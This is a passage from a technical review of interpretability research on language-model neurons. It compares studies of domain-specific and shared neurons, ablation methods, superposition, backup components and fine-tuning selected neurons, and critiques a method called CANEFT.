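The selected dimensions did better than random ones by 1.5 to 3.3 points, and the paper reports all four differences as statistically significant. The effect is real but modest. In Llama-3.1-8B, random dimensions gave 4.0 of the 6.4 points gained, so most of the benefit came from having examples at all. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has the largest gap, examples chosen with random dimensions made the model worse, and those chosen with the selected dimensions improved it by only a point.

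Retrieval with all the dimensions would have been a useful comparison. Random subsets discard most of the hidden state, so a small set that beats them might still be no better than the full vector. The four models were also tested only in the direction where retrieval helped most.

The comparisons with rival methods are unreliable. X-ICL adds explanations written by a language model to the examples, while Set-BSR chooses examples that together cover the content of the question. Despite these differences, the two methods have identical accuracies in all 36 combinations. At least one set of figures must be wrong, so the reported average improvement of 1.8% over the "state-of-the-art methods" can't be trusted. Yan and colleagues call the gains "modest" and the causal role of the neurons "preliminary", which seems about right.

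### Dividing neurons between languages

The older translation system by Xie and colleagues gives somewhat cleaner evidence that sharing some neurons and reserving others helps, though it divides neurons by language pair instead of by domain. On eight directions between English, Italian, Romanian and Dutch, it raised average BLEU from 28.87 for a model that shares everything to 30.12, a gain of 1.25 points. Adding a separate adapter for each language pair gained 0.78 points and used more parameters. The system's advantage shrank to 0.32 points in translation from English into twelve languages.

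Ranking neurons by activation size did about as well as ranking them by importance score, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the score. How the neurons are divided between languages seems to matter more than the exact formula used to divide them.

Translation improved as k, the threshold for assigning a specialized neuron to a language pair, rose to 0.7. It got worse as k approached 1, where each specialized neuron serves only the pair for which it is most important. Similar languages therefore seem to benefit from sharing some of these neurons.

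Xie and colleagues also set a random 20% of the general neurons to zero, which lowered BLEU by about 15 to 20 points in every language pair. Zeroing half of the neurons specific to one pair greatly harmed translation for that pair but had little effect on the others, which is good evidence of specialization. The result for general neurons is harder to interpret. They make up 90% of the neurons classified, so the test zeroed 18% of the total. Zeroing that many neurons chosen at random from the whole set might do as much damage, and the paper doesn't include that control.

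### Removing influential neurons

Ali and colleagues take the opposite approach to CANEFT by deleting influential neurons that they suspect of relying on shortcuts, such as a keyword that happened to appear with one answer in the training data. They score the neurons on ten examples, then search for the layer, and the share of its top-scoring neurons to delete, that give the highest accuracy.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 75.19% to 82.35%, and on a test of cause and effect from 88.8% to 95.2%. Scores rose on all six benchmarks in this model and in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Random pruning barely changed the scores and left several identical to two decimal places, which is surprising if it removed even 5% of a layer, the smallest share in the search.

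These gains are as large as many from fine-tuning, and they suggest that influential neurons may not be worth keeping. Influence here means a neuron's effect on the model's own top answer, whether or not that answer is right. A neuron that pushes the model toward "yes" on every question would rank high, and removing it could easily help.

The search step makes it harder to tell what the neurons do. It tries every layer with shares of neurons from 5% to 40%, which gives 256 combinations in a 32-layer model, and keeps the combination that works best. In some layers, removing the top neurons lowers accuracy, which Ali and colleagues interpret to mean that those neurons are essential for sound reasoning. A high influence score can therefore mark either harmful or useful neurons, and the search then has to use accuracy to tell them apart.

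The experiments also don't test whether the deleted neurons are specific to a dataset, because Ali and colleagues score neurons and measure the effect of pruning them on the same benchmark each time. A neuron that always pushes the model towards "yes" could be equally influential, and equally harmful, in every domain. Comparing its scores across datasets would reveal this, as would pruning the neurons found on one benchmark and testing the model on the others.

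## Do other experiments find neurons shared across domains?

Other experiments find shared neurons, but usually only a few. The most important neurons for very different tasks are mostly different, but they overlap far more than they would by chance. In some models, a few dozen neurons seem to be essential for every task. None of these experiments used CANEFT's selection rule, so they help show whether domain-invariant neurons exist but provide little evidence about whether CANEFT finds them.

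### Different kinds of reasoning use mostly different neurons

Han and colleagues made the broadest comparison, ranking neurons on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks test language, such as choosing between "stand" and "stands". Twenty test formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine test physical reasoning, for example whether an object will float, and nine test social reasoning, for example how someone feels after losing a competition.

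Attribution patching ranks the neurons for each task, with a slightly altered version of each problem as the contrasting input. Each task's set is the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the correct answer, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Across all pairs of tasks, the Jaccard overlap between the two sets averaged 12.9% when the tasks came from the same domain and 3.0% when they came from different domains.

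By the earlier formula, two random lists that each hold 0.1% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.05%. The overlap between domains is small but about 60 times higher than that. In Qwen2.5-32B, each list has about 1,769 neurons. The lists for two tasks from different domains share roughly 90 neurons, and those for two tasks from the same domain share roughly 390, while two random lists would share about two. The top neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers, which makes some overlap more likely, but random lists drawn from the same quarter of the layers would still overlap by only about 0.2%.

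Han and colleagues tested the lists by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on a different task, replacing those neurons' activations with their activations on the altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
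|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The differences in accuracy were statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning. The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. Some of its tasks are very similar, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the same-domain overlap to 11.4% and the same-domain loss of accuracy to 19.1 points, both still far above the figures for different domains.

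The accuracy loss also depends on the intervention. Inserting activations from the altered problem pushes the model toward the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered accuracy within formal reasoning by 32.9 points, whereas setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by only 6.2. Zeroing them lowered accuracy in other domains by 0.7 points, so the neurons were still much more important for their own domain.

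An overlap of 12.9% is fairly low even for tasks in the same domain, since it means that more than three quarters of one task's top neurons are missing from the other's list. Some of the difference is probably noise, because even two samples of the same kind of text give partly different lists. Splitting each of the 46 tasks in half and comparing the lists from the two halves would show the highest overlap one could expect.

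### Do similar prompts explain the overlap?

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and also checked for the effect of shared vocabulary. They measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways, from counts of shared words to sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning). They sorted the tasks into four groups using each measure and compared the groups with the four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Groups based on neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of the prompts, sentence embeddings, scored 0.39, and the input vectors of Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.04.

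They also used a regression to test whether two tasks from the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. Same-domain tasks did share more, but the effect was only 0.14 standard deviations after controlling for similarity in sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three similarity measures. Similar meaning therefore seems to explain part of the overlap, but not all of it.

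The GPT-2 control is hard to interpret because GPT-2 failed most of the reasoning problems. It solved both versions of a problem 77% of the time in the language tasks but only 3 to 9% of the time in the reasoning tasks. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap between them, but this fell to 1.6 times without the language tasks (p = 0.05). This shows that the prompts alone don't produce the four domains. But if a model ignores the detail that changed between the two versions, attribution patching has little to measure, so GPT-2 would probably show a weak pattern even if vocabulary explained much of the overlap in larger models.

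Prompt format is another possible explanation. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. The shared format could raise the overlap within physical reasoning, and might also be why physical tasks overlap most with other domains.

### Academic subjects and languages

Law, medicine and IT are much closer to each other than grammar is to physics, so a study of academic subjects is more relevant to CANEFT. Armstrong and colleagues compared four groups of subjects: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. In a separate comparison, the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which together have 939,008 feed-forward neurons.

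They scored each neuron by the share of its activity that fell in each of the four domains. A neuron equally active in all four would have a 25% share in each. They called a neuron strongly selective if more than 60% of its activity was in one domain, which makes it more than 4.5 times as active there as it is on average in the other three.

None of the 939,008 neurons was strongly selective for an academic subject. In every model, 99% of neurons had a highest share of 38.8% or less. For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons in each model passed the 60% threshold.

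Even so, a simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time. These results are compatible because many small differences can add up. Suppose the average activation of each of 100 neurons differs between two equally common subjects by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the neurons vary independently. A classifier using one neuron would be right 54% of the time, while one using all 100 would be right 84% of the time. Each neuron would carry about 0.007 bits about the subject, less than the 0.01 bits treated as negligible in the earlier example of an equivalence test. A classifier can therefore identify the domain from a group of neurons even if every neuron in the group passes a test for invariance.

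The 60% threshold can also miss neurons that respond to a subject's vocabulary. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0.1 on ordinary words and 5 on medical terms, which make up 2% of biomedical text and never occur elsewhere. Its average activation would be 0.198 in biomedicine and 0.1 in each of the other subjects, so its biomedical share would be only 40%, even though it responds 50 times as strongly to medical terms.

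Next, Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each domain and subtracted the effect of zeroing the same number of random neurons. For languages and code, the loss in the matching domain rose by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats per token in the three models. The average change in the other domains was between −0.06 and +0.01 nats. The largest effect came from zeroing the Chinese neurons in Mistral-7B, which raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 on English. A rise of 8.58 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 5,000.

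Academic subjects seem to have neurons that matter more to them than to other subjects, although the separation is much weaker than for languages. Zeroing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 12 to 18 points on that subject and 3 to 8 points on the others. The paper describes these results as flat and reports that the ratio between the two losses was never above 2.4. That limit can't be right, because the model with the smallest loss on other subjects, 3.1 points, lost at least 12.1 points on the matching ones, a ratio of at least 3.9.

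Neurons that look specific to one domain can also serve another. In all three models, zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in English, by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered it by at most 4 points. The test used only 150 problems, so each difference has a standard error of about 5 points, but the effect of the code neurons was much larger than that in every model. If Armstrong and colleagues had included mathematics as a fifth domain, some of these neurons might not have counted as specific to code.

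### A hallucination detector that doesn't transfer

If the same neurons played the same role in every domain, a detector trained on them in one domain should also work in the others. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, though they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and security flaws in computer code.

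In one experiment, researchers multiplied each neuron's activation by the length of its weight vector in the down projection, to measure how much the neuron adds to the residual stream. They then trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from a small selection of neurons. Its average AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, was 0.783 in the domain used for training and 0.563 in the others, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

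Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucinations involve different neurons in different domains, but their results don't establish this because they didn't compare the selected neurons between domains. Two classifiers could use the same neurons with different weights. In Phi-3.5-mini, a classifier trained on law had an AUROC of only 0.256 on moral judgement. Unrelated neurons would give about 0.5, so a result this low suggests that the classifier uses a signal that is also present in moral judgement but has the opposite meaning there.

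Comparing the lists would be difficult anyway, because they are unstable. Retraining the same classifier with different random seeds produced sets of selected neurons with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.467 (range 0.351 to 0.640). This is a common problem with classifiers that use few inputs. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier needs only one, and small differences in training determine which. An overlap of 0.4 between law and science could therefore be close to the maximum.

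The format of the answers may explain part of the failure to transfer. Transfer was best between law and science, the only two datasets with ordinary multiple-choice questions, with an AUROC of 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both fields require structured logical reasoning, but the shared format seems a simpler explanation.

The selected neurons predicted errors, but zeroing them changed the rate of wrong answers by only about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They may be useful for detecting mistakes, but this experiment is weak evidence about which neurons a model uses to answer questions in each domain.

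### Small groups that every domain needs

Neurons shared by several domains can be very important to a model. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks neurons separately for mathematics, Python programming and Wikipedia text. A neuron ranks high if its contribution consistently points in the same direction as the layer's whole output. Of the feed-forward neurons in the top 1% of their layer for at least one domain, 8.5% were in the top 1% for all three, compared with about 0.003% for random lists. The figure was 26.4% for attention layers, where the paper counts each channel of the attention heads' combined output as a neuron.

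In their ablations of Qwen3-4B, zeroing a domain's top neurons also affected text outside that domain. Zeroing the top five programming neurons in each feed-forward layer, 180 in total, raised perplexity by 264% on programming problems and by 741% on Wikipedia text. But accuracy on general-knowledge questions hardly changed, so whether zeroing these neurons causes "harm everywhere" depends on how harm is measured. Zeroing ten or more of the top neurons per layer severely damaged the model's writing in general.

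Wang and colleagues then excluded neurons that also ranked high for Wikipedia text. Zeroing the top 1% of the remaining programming neurons in the feed-forward layers cut accuracy on programming problems from 82.3% to 3.2%. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 94.4% to 85.4%, while general knowledge stayed at about 82%. This is good evidence that an ordinary ranking for one domain includes both generally important neurons and more specialized ones.

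Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that are strongly active in every domain. They ran each model on four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks, and kept only neurons that were among the most active for all four. They then zeroed different shares of the highest-ranked neurons to find a small set, which they call "keystone neurons", whose loss makes the model collapse.

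Llama-3.1-8B has only 30 keystone neurons out of 1,245,184, and its chat version has 90. The total of 1,245,184 is larger than the usual count because Ji and colleagues treat rows or columns of the weight matrices as neurons, including those in attention layers. Zeroing the chat model's 90 keystone neurons reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks and raised perplexity on web text from about 12 to 522. Zeroing 90 random neurons changed accuracy by about two points at most.

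The keystone sets are also much more stable than the lists of hallucination neurons. When Ji and colleagues repeated the search with different prompts for the same four kinds of task, the sets overlapped by 74 to 97% on average, depending on the model.

Of all the neurons in these experiments, keystone neurons come closest to being domain-invariant. They are strongly active in every domain tested, their activations vary relatively little between tokens, and the model fails in every domain without them. But it is unclear what they do. Removing them reduced accuracy to zero on the four-option general-knowledge questions, where guessing would give about 25%, so the model had stopped giving usable answers. Any fault that garbled the output would have the same effect on every benchmark, even if the neurons had no role in reasoning. The neurons do seem to carry information that changes from token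 to token, because fixing them at their average activations also reduced accuracy to zero.

Ji and colleagues report that fine-tuning only the keystone neurons improved performance on mathematics and safety more than full fine-tuning did, and preserved other abilities better. This supports the idea of training a few neurons that serve every domain, but not CANEFT's way of choosing them.

Armstrong and colleagues found highly selective neurons, but models also have neurons that serve many languages. Chen and colleagues examined 20 models in six languages and found that roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons were important in all six. These shared neurons made up about half of each language's important neurons. If six lists of the same size were drawn at random, even one neuron appearing on all six would be extremely unlikely.

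In newer versions of the same model series, performance in different languages improved and the ratio of shared to other language neurons increased. Removing a shared neuron also tended to become more damaging relative to removing one of the others. However, Chen and colleagues call a neuron "exclusive" to a language if it is missing from any of the six languages' lists, so a neuron that serves five languages would count as exclusive to each of them. Their ratio therefore probably understates how much the languages share.

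### Why the studies seem to disagree

The overlap between domains ranges from far above chance to below it:

| Study | Domains compared | Share of neurons listed | Overlap | Overlap of random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Two tasks from different cognitive domains | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics, programming and Wikipedia together | 1% | 8.5% | 0.003% |
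| Armstrong and colleagues | Two academic subjects | 2% | 0 to 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Two languages, or a language and code | 2% | 0 to 0.3% | 1.0% |

The low figures in the last two rows are largely due to the measure. A neuron's shares of activity add up to 100%, so a high share in one domain leaves less for the others, and few neurons can rank near the top for two domains. The lists would hardly overlap even if many neurons were important in every domain.

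Before making their lists, Armstrong and colleagues also removed the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity across all domains, because zeroing such neurons hurts performance in every domain. This makes sense in a search for domain-specific neurons, but it discards some of the neurons most likely to be domain-invariant.

Whether a study finds a shared neuron can depend on the measure it uses. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 5 on every token of every text, and the model can't work without it. Ji and colleagues would select it as a keystone neuron, while Armstrong and colleagues would probably remove it before ranking. Han and colleagues would give it a score near zero, because its activation is about the same for both versions of a problem. Their main ablation wouldn't reveal its importance either, because it would replace the activation with a nearly identical value.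 CANEFT would also reject the neuron if its importance score were as steady as its activation.

The breadth of the domains also affects the overlap. The 3.0% in the first row is the overlap between tasks as different as grammar and physics. CANEFT's domains all involve translation, so their lists of important neurons should overlap by more than 3.0%, and perhaps by more than the 12.9% for different tasks within one cognitive domain. The lack of strongly selective neurons for academic subjects fits this expectation, although a neuron can be similarly active in two subjects without being similarly important to both.

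Finally, longer lists make domains look more alike. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison with lists of four different sizes:

| Share of neurons listed | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Overlap of random lists | Between domains, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% | 96 times |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 60 times |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 9 times |
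| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 4 times |

With the shortest lists, the overlap within domains is more than five times the overlap between them, which suggests strong specialization. With the longest lists, it is only 1.4 times as high, and the domain hardly seems to matter. However, the shortest lists also exceed chance overlap by the widest margin. The highest-ranked neurons are therefore the most specialized when compared with tasks from the same domain, but the most shared when compared with random lists.

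## Why can a well-scored neuron still be the wrong place to look?

A neuron's importance score can be accurate and still mislead, because it describes one neuron while the rest of the model stays intact. Another neuron may be able to do the same job, or the scored neuron may do unrelated jobs in different domains. Rules that select neurons by activation alone can also pick neurons that carry information the model doesn't use.

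### Information that the model encodes but doesn't use

A common way to study neurons is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from their activations. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested whether the model also uses the neurons that help a probe. They treated each of the 768 dimensions of the hidden state in a multilingual version of BERT as a neuron. Each of their 156 test cases combines a language, a grammatical property such as tense or gender, and one of three layers.

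They compared three rankings of neurons. "Linear" ranks neurons by the weights of a linear probe, and "Probeless" ranks them by the difference in average activation between two groups, such as past and present tense. IDANI uses these two rankings for domains. "Gaussian" adds one neuron at a time, choosing whichever most improves a probe that assumes bell-shaped activations.

The Gaussian ranking gave the highest probing accuracy for small sets of neurons, and Probeless usually gave the lowest. The order changed when the researchers shifted the top neurons toward another tense or gender, as IDANI does for domains. They counted how often the predicted word changed only in that property, as when "makes" becomes "made". For English tense in layer 2, shifting the top 30 Probeless neurons changed 38% of words this way, while Gaussian needed 150 neurons to reach 26%.

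Probing accuracy also depends on the quality of the probe. The Gaussian probe sometimes did better with random neurons than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked neurons, partly because the Gaussian probe tended to memorize each word's label.

The type of intervention made an even larger difference. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons changed the gender of the predicted word and nothing else in 37% of cases, while zeroing the same 50 never did. In most test cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 caused no extra errors. However, the shifts were up to eight times the gap between the two averages, so they show that the model can respond to these neurons but not that it normally relies on them. The interventions also covered only English, Spanish and French.

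*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) makes a similar argument about language neurons. It criticizes LAPE, the entropy method, for selecting neurons by how often they activate without checking whether the model depends on them. CRANE instead estimates each neuron's contribution by dividing the model's output backward among the neurons, layer by layer. It then selects neurons whose contributions in one language have unusually heavy tails.

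They zeroed each set of neurons in Llama-2-7B and measured accuracy on a multiple-choice test in the matching language. Their results give these losses, in percentage points:

| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 0.0 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| CRANE | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14.9 |
| Same number of random neurons | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Zeroing LAPE's neurons did less damage than zeroing random ones in all three languages, and zeroing its Vietnamese neurons slightly improved Vietnamese scores. Zeroing CRANE's Chinese neurons also did less damage than zeroing random ones, although the paper describes CRANE as consistently better than both alternatives. CRANE's English neurons weren't specific to English, since zeroing them also lowered scores by 9.1 points in Vietnamese and 6.7 in Chinese. Guessing gives about 25% on these tests, so the model lost roughly half of its margin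 over guessing in English and about 70% or more in the other two languages.

These results don't rule out activation as a guide. Armstrong and colleagues also selected neurons by activity, and zeroing those neurons greatly raised the loss on the matching language. Multiple-choice accuracy may be a poor measure of language ability, especially in a model that starts only 10 to 20 points above guessing.

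Activation times gradient is less prone to this problem than activation alone, because the gradient is zero if nothing later in the model responds to the neuron. The mutual information step needs more care, because a neuron's score can reveal the domain even if the model doesn't use the neuron to treat the domains differently.

### Several features in one neuron, one feature in several neurons

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this is a date". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate for unrelated features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains this with the usual hypothesis, superposition, under which networks represent more features than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons.

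The neuron in the earlier example responds to contract phrases in law and drug dosages in medicine. Suppose its activation is 2 when a sentence contains either one and 0 otherwise. Contract phrases occur in 30% of law sentences and dosages in 30% of medical sentences, and neither occurs in the other domain. If the gradient is −0.2 in both cases, the score is 0.4 for 30% of the sentences in each domain and 0 for the rest. The mutual information between score and domain is then zero and the average importance is the same in both domains, so the neuron looks perfectly invariant.

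Fine-tuning this neuron could cause the interference that CANEFT tries to avoid. If training on contracts adds a vector v to the neuron's down-projection weights, the layer will add an extra 2v to the residual stream for every dosage, whether or not that helps medical translation.

A search for single invariant neurons can also miss an invariant feature that two neurons share. Suppose the model represents negation as the sum of neurons P and Q. In negated law sentences, P is 1 and Q is 0, while in negated medical sentences P is 0 and Q is 1. The sum is 1 in both domains, so the feature is invariant. But either neuron's activation identifies the domain with certainty, and so does its score if the gradients are the same in both domains. The search would therefore reject both neurons.

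*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) recommends treating each gated neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. At high activations, the positive side responds to inputs along u + g and the negative side to inputs along u − g, where u and g are the neuron's weights in the up and gate projections. These directions are nearly at right angles, so the two sides respond to largely unrelated inputs. An importance score merges them by taking the absolute value. A neuron could therefore have the same score in law and medicine even if its activations were strongly positive in law and strongly negative in medicine. Recording the sign of the activation would reveal this and would take almost no extra work.

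Researchers disagree about how serious polysemanticity is. Some have responded to it by replacing neurons with learned units, in the hope that each unit has a single meaning. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units out of a much larger set. A transcoder uses the same kind of units to imitate what the whole feed-forward layer does.

In an automated test by Shabalin and Piotrowski, a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder unit's. Neurons did noticeably worse when the test also included weaker activations. This matters for importance scores because they come from the whole range of activations.

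Neurons were also poor at representing specific phrases. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder unit had its strongest activation on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron did so in almost none. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several meanings, whereas the transcoder had units specific to red.

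On the other hand, many transcoder units were near-copies of single neurons. These copies made up more than half of the transcoder's activity in the late layers of several models. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the units that reappeared were such copies. This suggests that neurons are real units of the model's computation rather than an arbitrary way to divide it up.

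The copies were rare in early layers, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest this may be because early neurons are more polysemantic. CANEFT selects mostly from the lower and middle layers, so many of the neurons it selects may be in the layers where single neurons are hardest to interpret.

Arora and colleagues make a stronger case for neurons. In their tests of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons preserved almost all of Llama-3.1-8B's preference for the correct verb form when they set every other neuron to its mean value. Removing those 200 eliminated most of the preference. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many features. They chose the neurons using 300 sentence pairs per task and tested them on 40 others, so the result isn't just a fit to the selection examples.

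In a second experiment, they asked the model 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Rescaling the activation of a single neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. But these are narrow tasks with fixed templates. A neuron that controls "capital" in these questions could have other functions in a contract or a film script.

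Groups of neurons may be more useful to study than single neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) reports that models represent a concept by adding up the effects of several neurons, and reuse the same neurons for other concepts. The groups it identified were about as interpretable as the units of sparse autoencoders and better for steering the model's output.

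Sharing also seems to make models harder to change selectively. In *unlearning*, researchers train a model to lose some knowledge and keep the rest. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes tests of three unlearning algorithms on models whose representations overlapped to different degrees. All three algorithms achieved better trade-offs between forgetting and retaining on models with less overlap.

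### Backups and counterweights

Importance scores treat neurons one at a time, but their effects don't simply add up. Suppose neurons R and S each have an activation of 1, and later layers respond to their total only up to 1. If the total falls to zero, the loss rises by 0.6. Ablating either neuron leaves a total of 1 and does no harm. Their gradients are also zero, because a small change to either one leaves the total above 1. Now suppose instead that the model needs both neurons:

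| | Rise in loss, one removed | Sum of the two single effects | Rise in loss, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and S are interchangeable | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The model needs both | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Single effects miss the damage entirely in the first row and count it twice in the second.

Redundancy can also make an invariant neuron look domain-specific. If S is active only in law, ablating R doesn't raise the loss in law but raises it by 0.6 in subtitles. R then appears to be a subtitle neuron, even though it does the same thing in both domains.

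A well-known example of such backups involves attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small uses three heads to copy the name "Mary" to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

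They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to a useless component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone, so no formula based only on these quantities can reliably tell the two apart. They therefore remove the main heads first and measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grows. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

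In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) report a related effect in neurons but explain it differently. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict, which is good evidence that single neurons can matter a great deal.

Some later neurons seemed to compensate when the researchers disturbed the core. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these neurons don't switch on in response to damage. They already push against the core in the normal model, and that push weakens or reverses when the core's signal changes. A later neuron's contribution to the verdict approximately follows a straight line:

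E(λ) = own + γλ

λ is the strength and sign of the core's signal. It is 1 in the normal model, −1 when the core takes its value from the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. "Own" is the part of the neuron's contribution that doesn't depend on the core. If γ is negative, the neuron is a counterweight. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

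Of the 81 later units they tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. They chose units connected to words for truth and falsity, so this ratio may not hold elsewhere. But the result shows that even the sign of a neuron's contribution can depend on what else the researcher has changed.

Dose also explains why zero ablation can give misleading comparisons between domains. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for singular subjects and 1 for plural subjects in law, but 1 and −1 in subtitles. The gap is 2 in both domains, so the neuron separates singular from plural equally well in each. For a singular subject, setting the activation to zero changes it by 3 in law, which is a dose of −2, but by only 1 in subtitles, which is a dose of 0. If the effect is linear, ablation will look three times as harmful in law. Setting the neuron to each domain's midpoint, 2 in law and 0 in subtitles,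 would remove this difference.

### Finding a capability and changing it

CANEFT is based on the assumption that the neurons that matter most for translation are good ones to train. Research on editing facts in language models gives reasons to doubt this.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To locate a fact, they scrambled the model's input for the subject, such as "Paris", then restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then edited the weights of a single feed-forward layer to make the model give a false answer.

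Editing a fact worked no better in the layers where it had been located. The correlation between the location results and editing success was close to zero in most layers and −0.13 in layer 6, the standard choice for the editing method. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location results raised this to only 94.8%.

These percentages are less dramatic than they look because there was little variation to explain. Edits had an average success score above 96% in every tested layer except the last. The more important finding is that editing works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be located. When the researchers made the editing task more like their location test, the location results did help predict success, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

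Earlier researchers had used integrated gradients to find a few "knowledge neurons" for each fact. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar in BERT. They found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of the words but rarely changed which one was more probable. The method adjusts its threshold until it has two to five neurons, so it was guaranteed to find a small set. But it wasn't guaranteed to find the same neuron for both singular words, so the neurons do seem to be connected to grammatical number, even though they don't determine it alone.

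Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption during fine-tuning in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They located 800 weight matrices that mattered for a task and trained only those. On arithmetic, this worked better than full fine-tuning but no better than training 800 random matrices with the same balance of attention and feed-forward matrices. They suggest that different matrices become important during training, so a selection made beforehand freezes some that the model would later need.

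Feed-forward components changed less than attention components, which is more encouraging for CANEFT. When the researchers trained a model to forget biological knowledge, which depends more on feed-forward layers, the located components beat random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 points on retained accuracy. For a pattern-copying skill that depends more on attention, the differences were 0.3 and 0.8 points. These gaps are fairly small.

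They also selected components from a fine-tuned model, then trained those components in the original model. This improved results on arithmetic. A similar test for CANEFT would be to recompute the importance scores after fine-tuning and see how much of the top 1% has changed.

There is also evidence for selecting neurons before editing. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that edits were less successful, and transferred less well to related questions, when random neurons replaced the selected ones. The function of the edited layers may matter too. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the layers that look up a fact instead of those that later extract it for the answer, because editing the later layers could leave the fact in the residual stream, where another route through the model might still extract it.

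The simplest alternative is to try fine-tuning different parts of the model and keep whichever works best. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) chose which parts to fine-tune this way, and its method outperformed leading editing techniques, including on models with up to 72 billion parameters. CANEFT similarly did much better with its selected neurons than with random ones, which supports training the selected neurons whatever their role was before training.

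### Checks on a group of neurons

Because neurons share features and have backups, the main test of a selection should be to ablate the whole group. A reasonable procedure would be:

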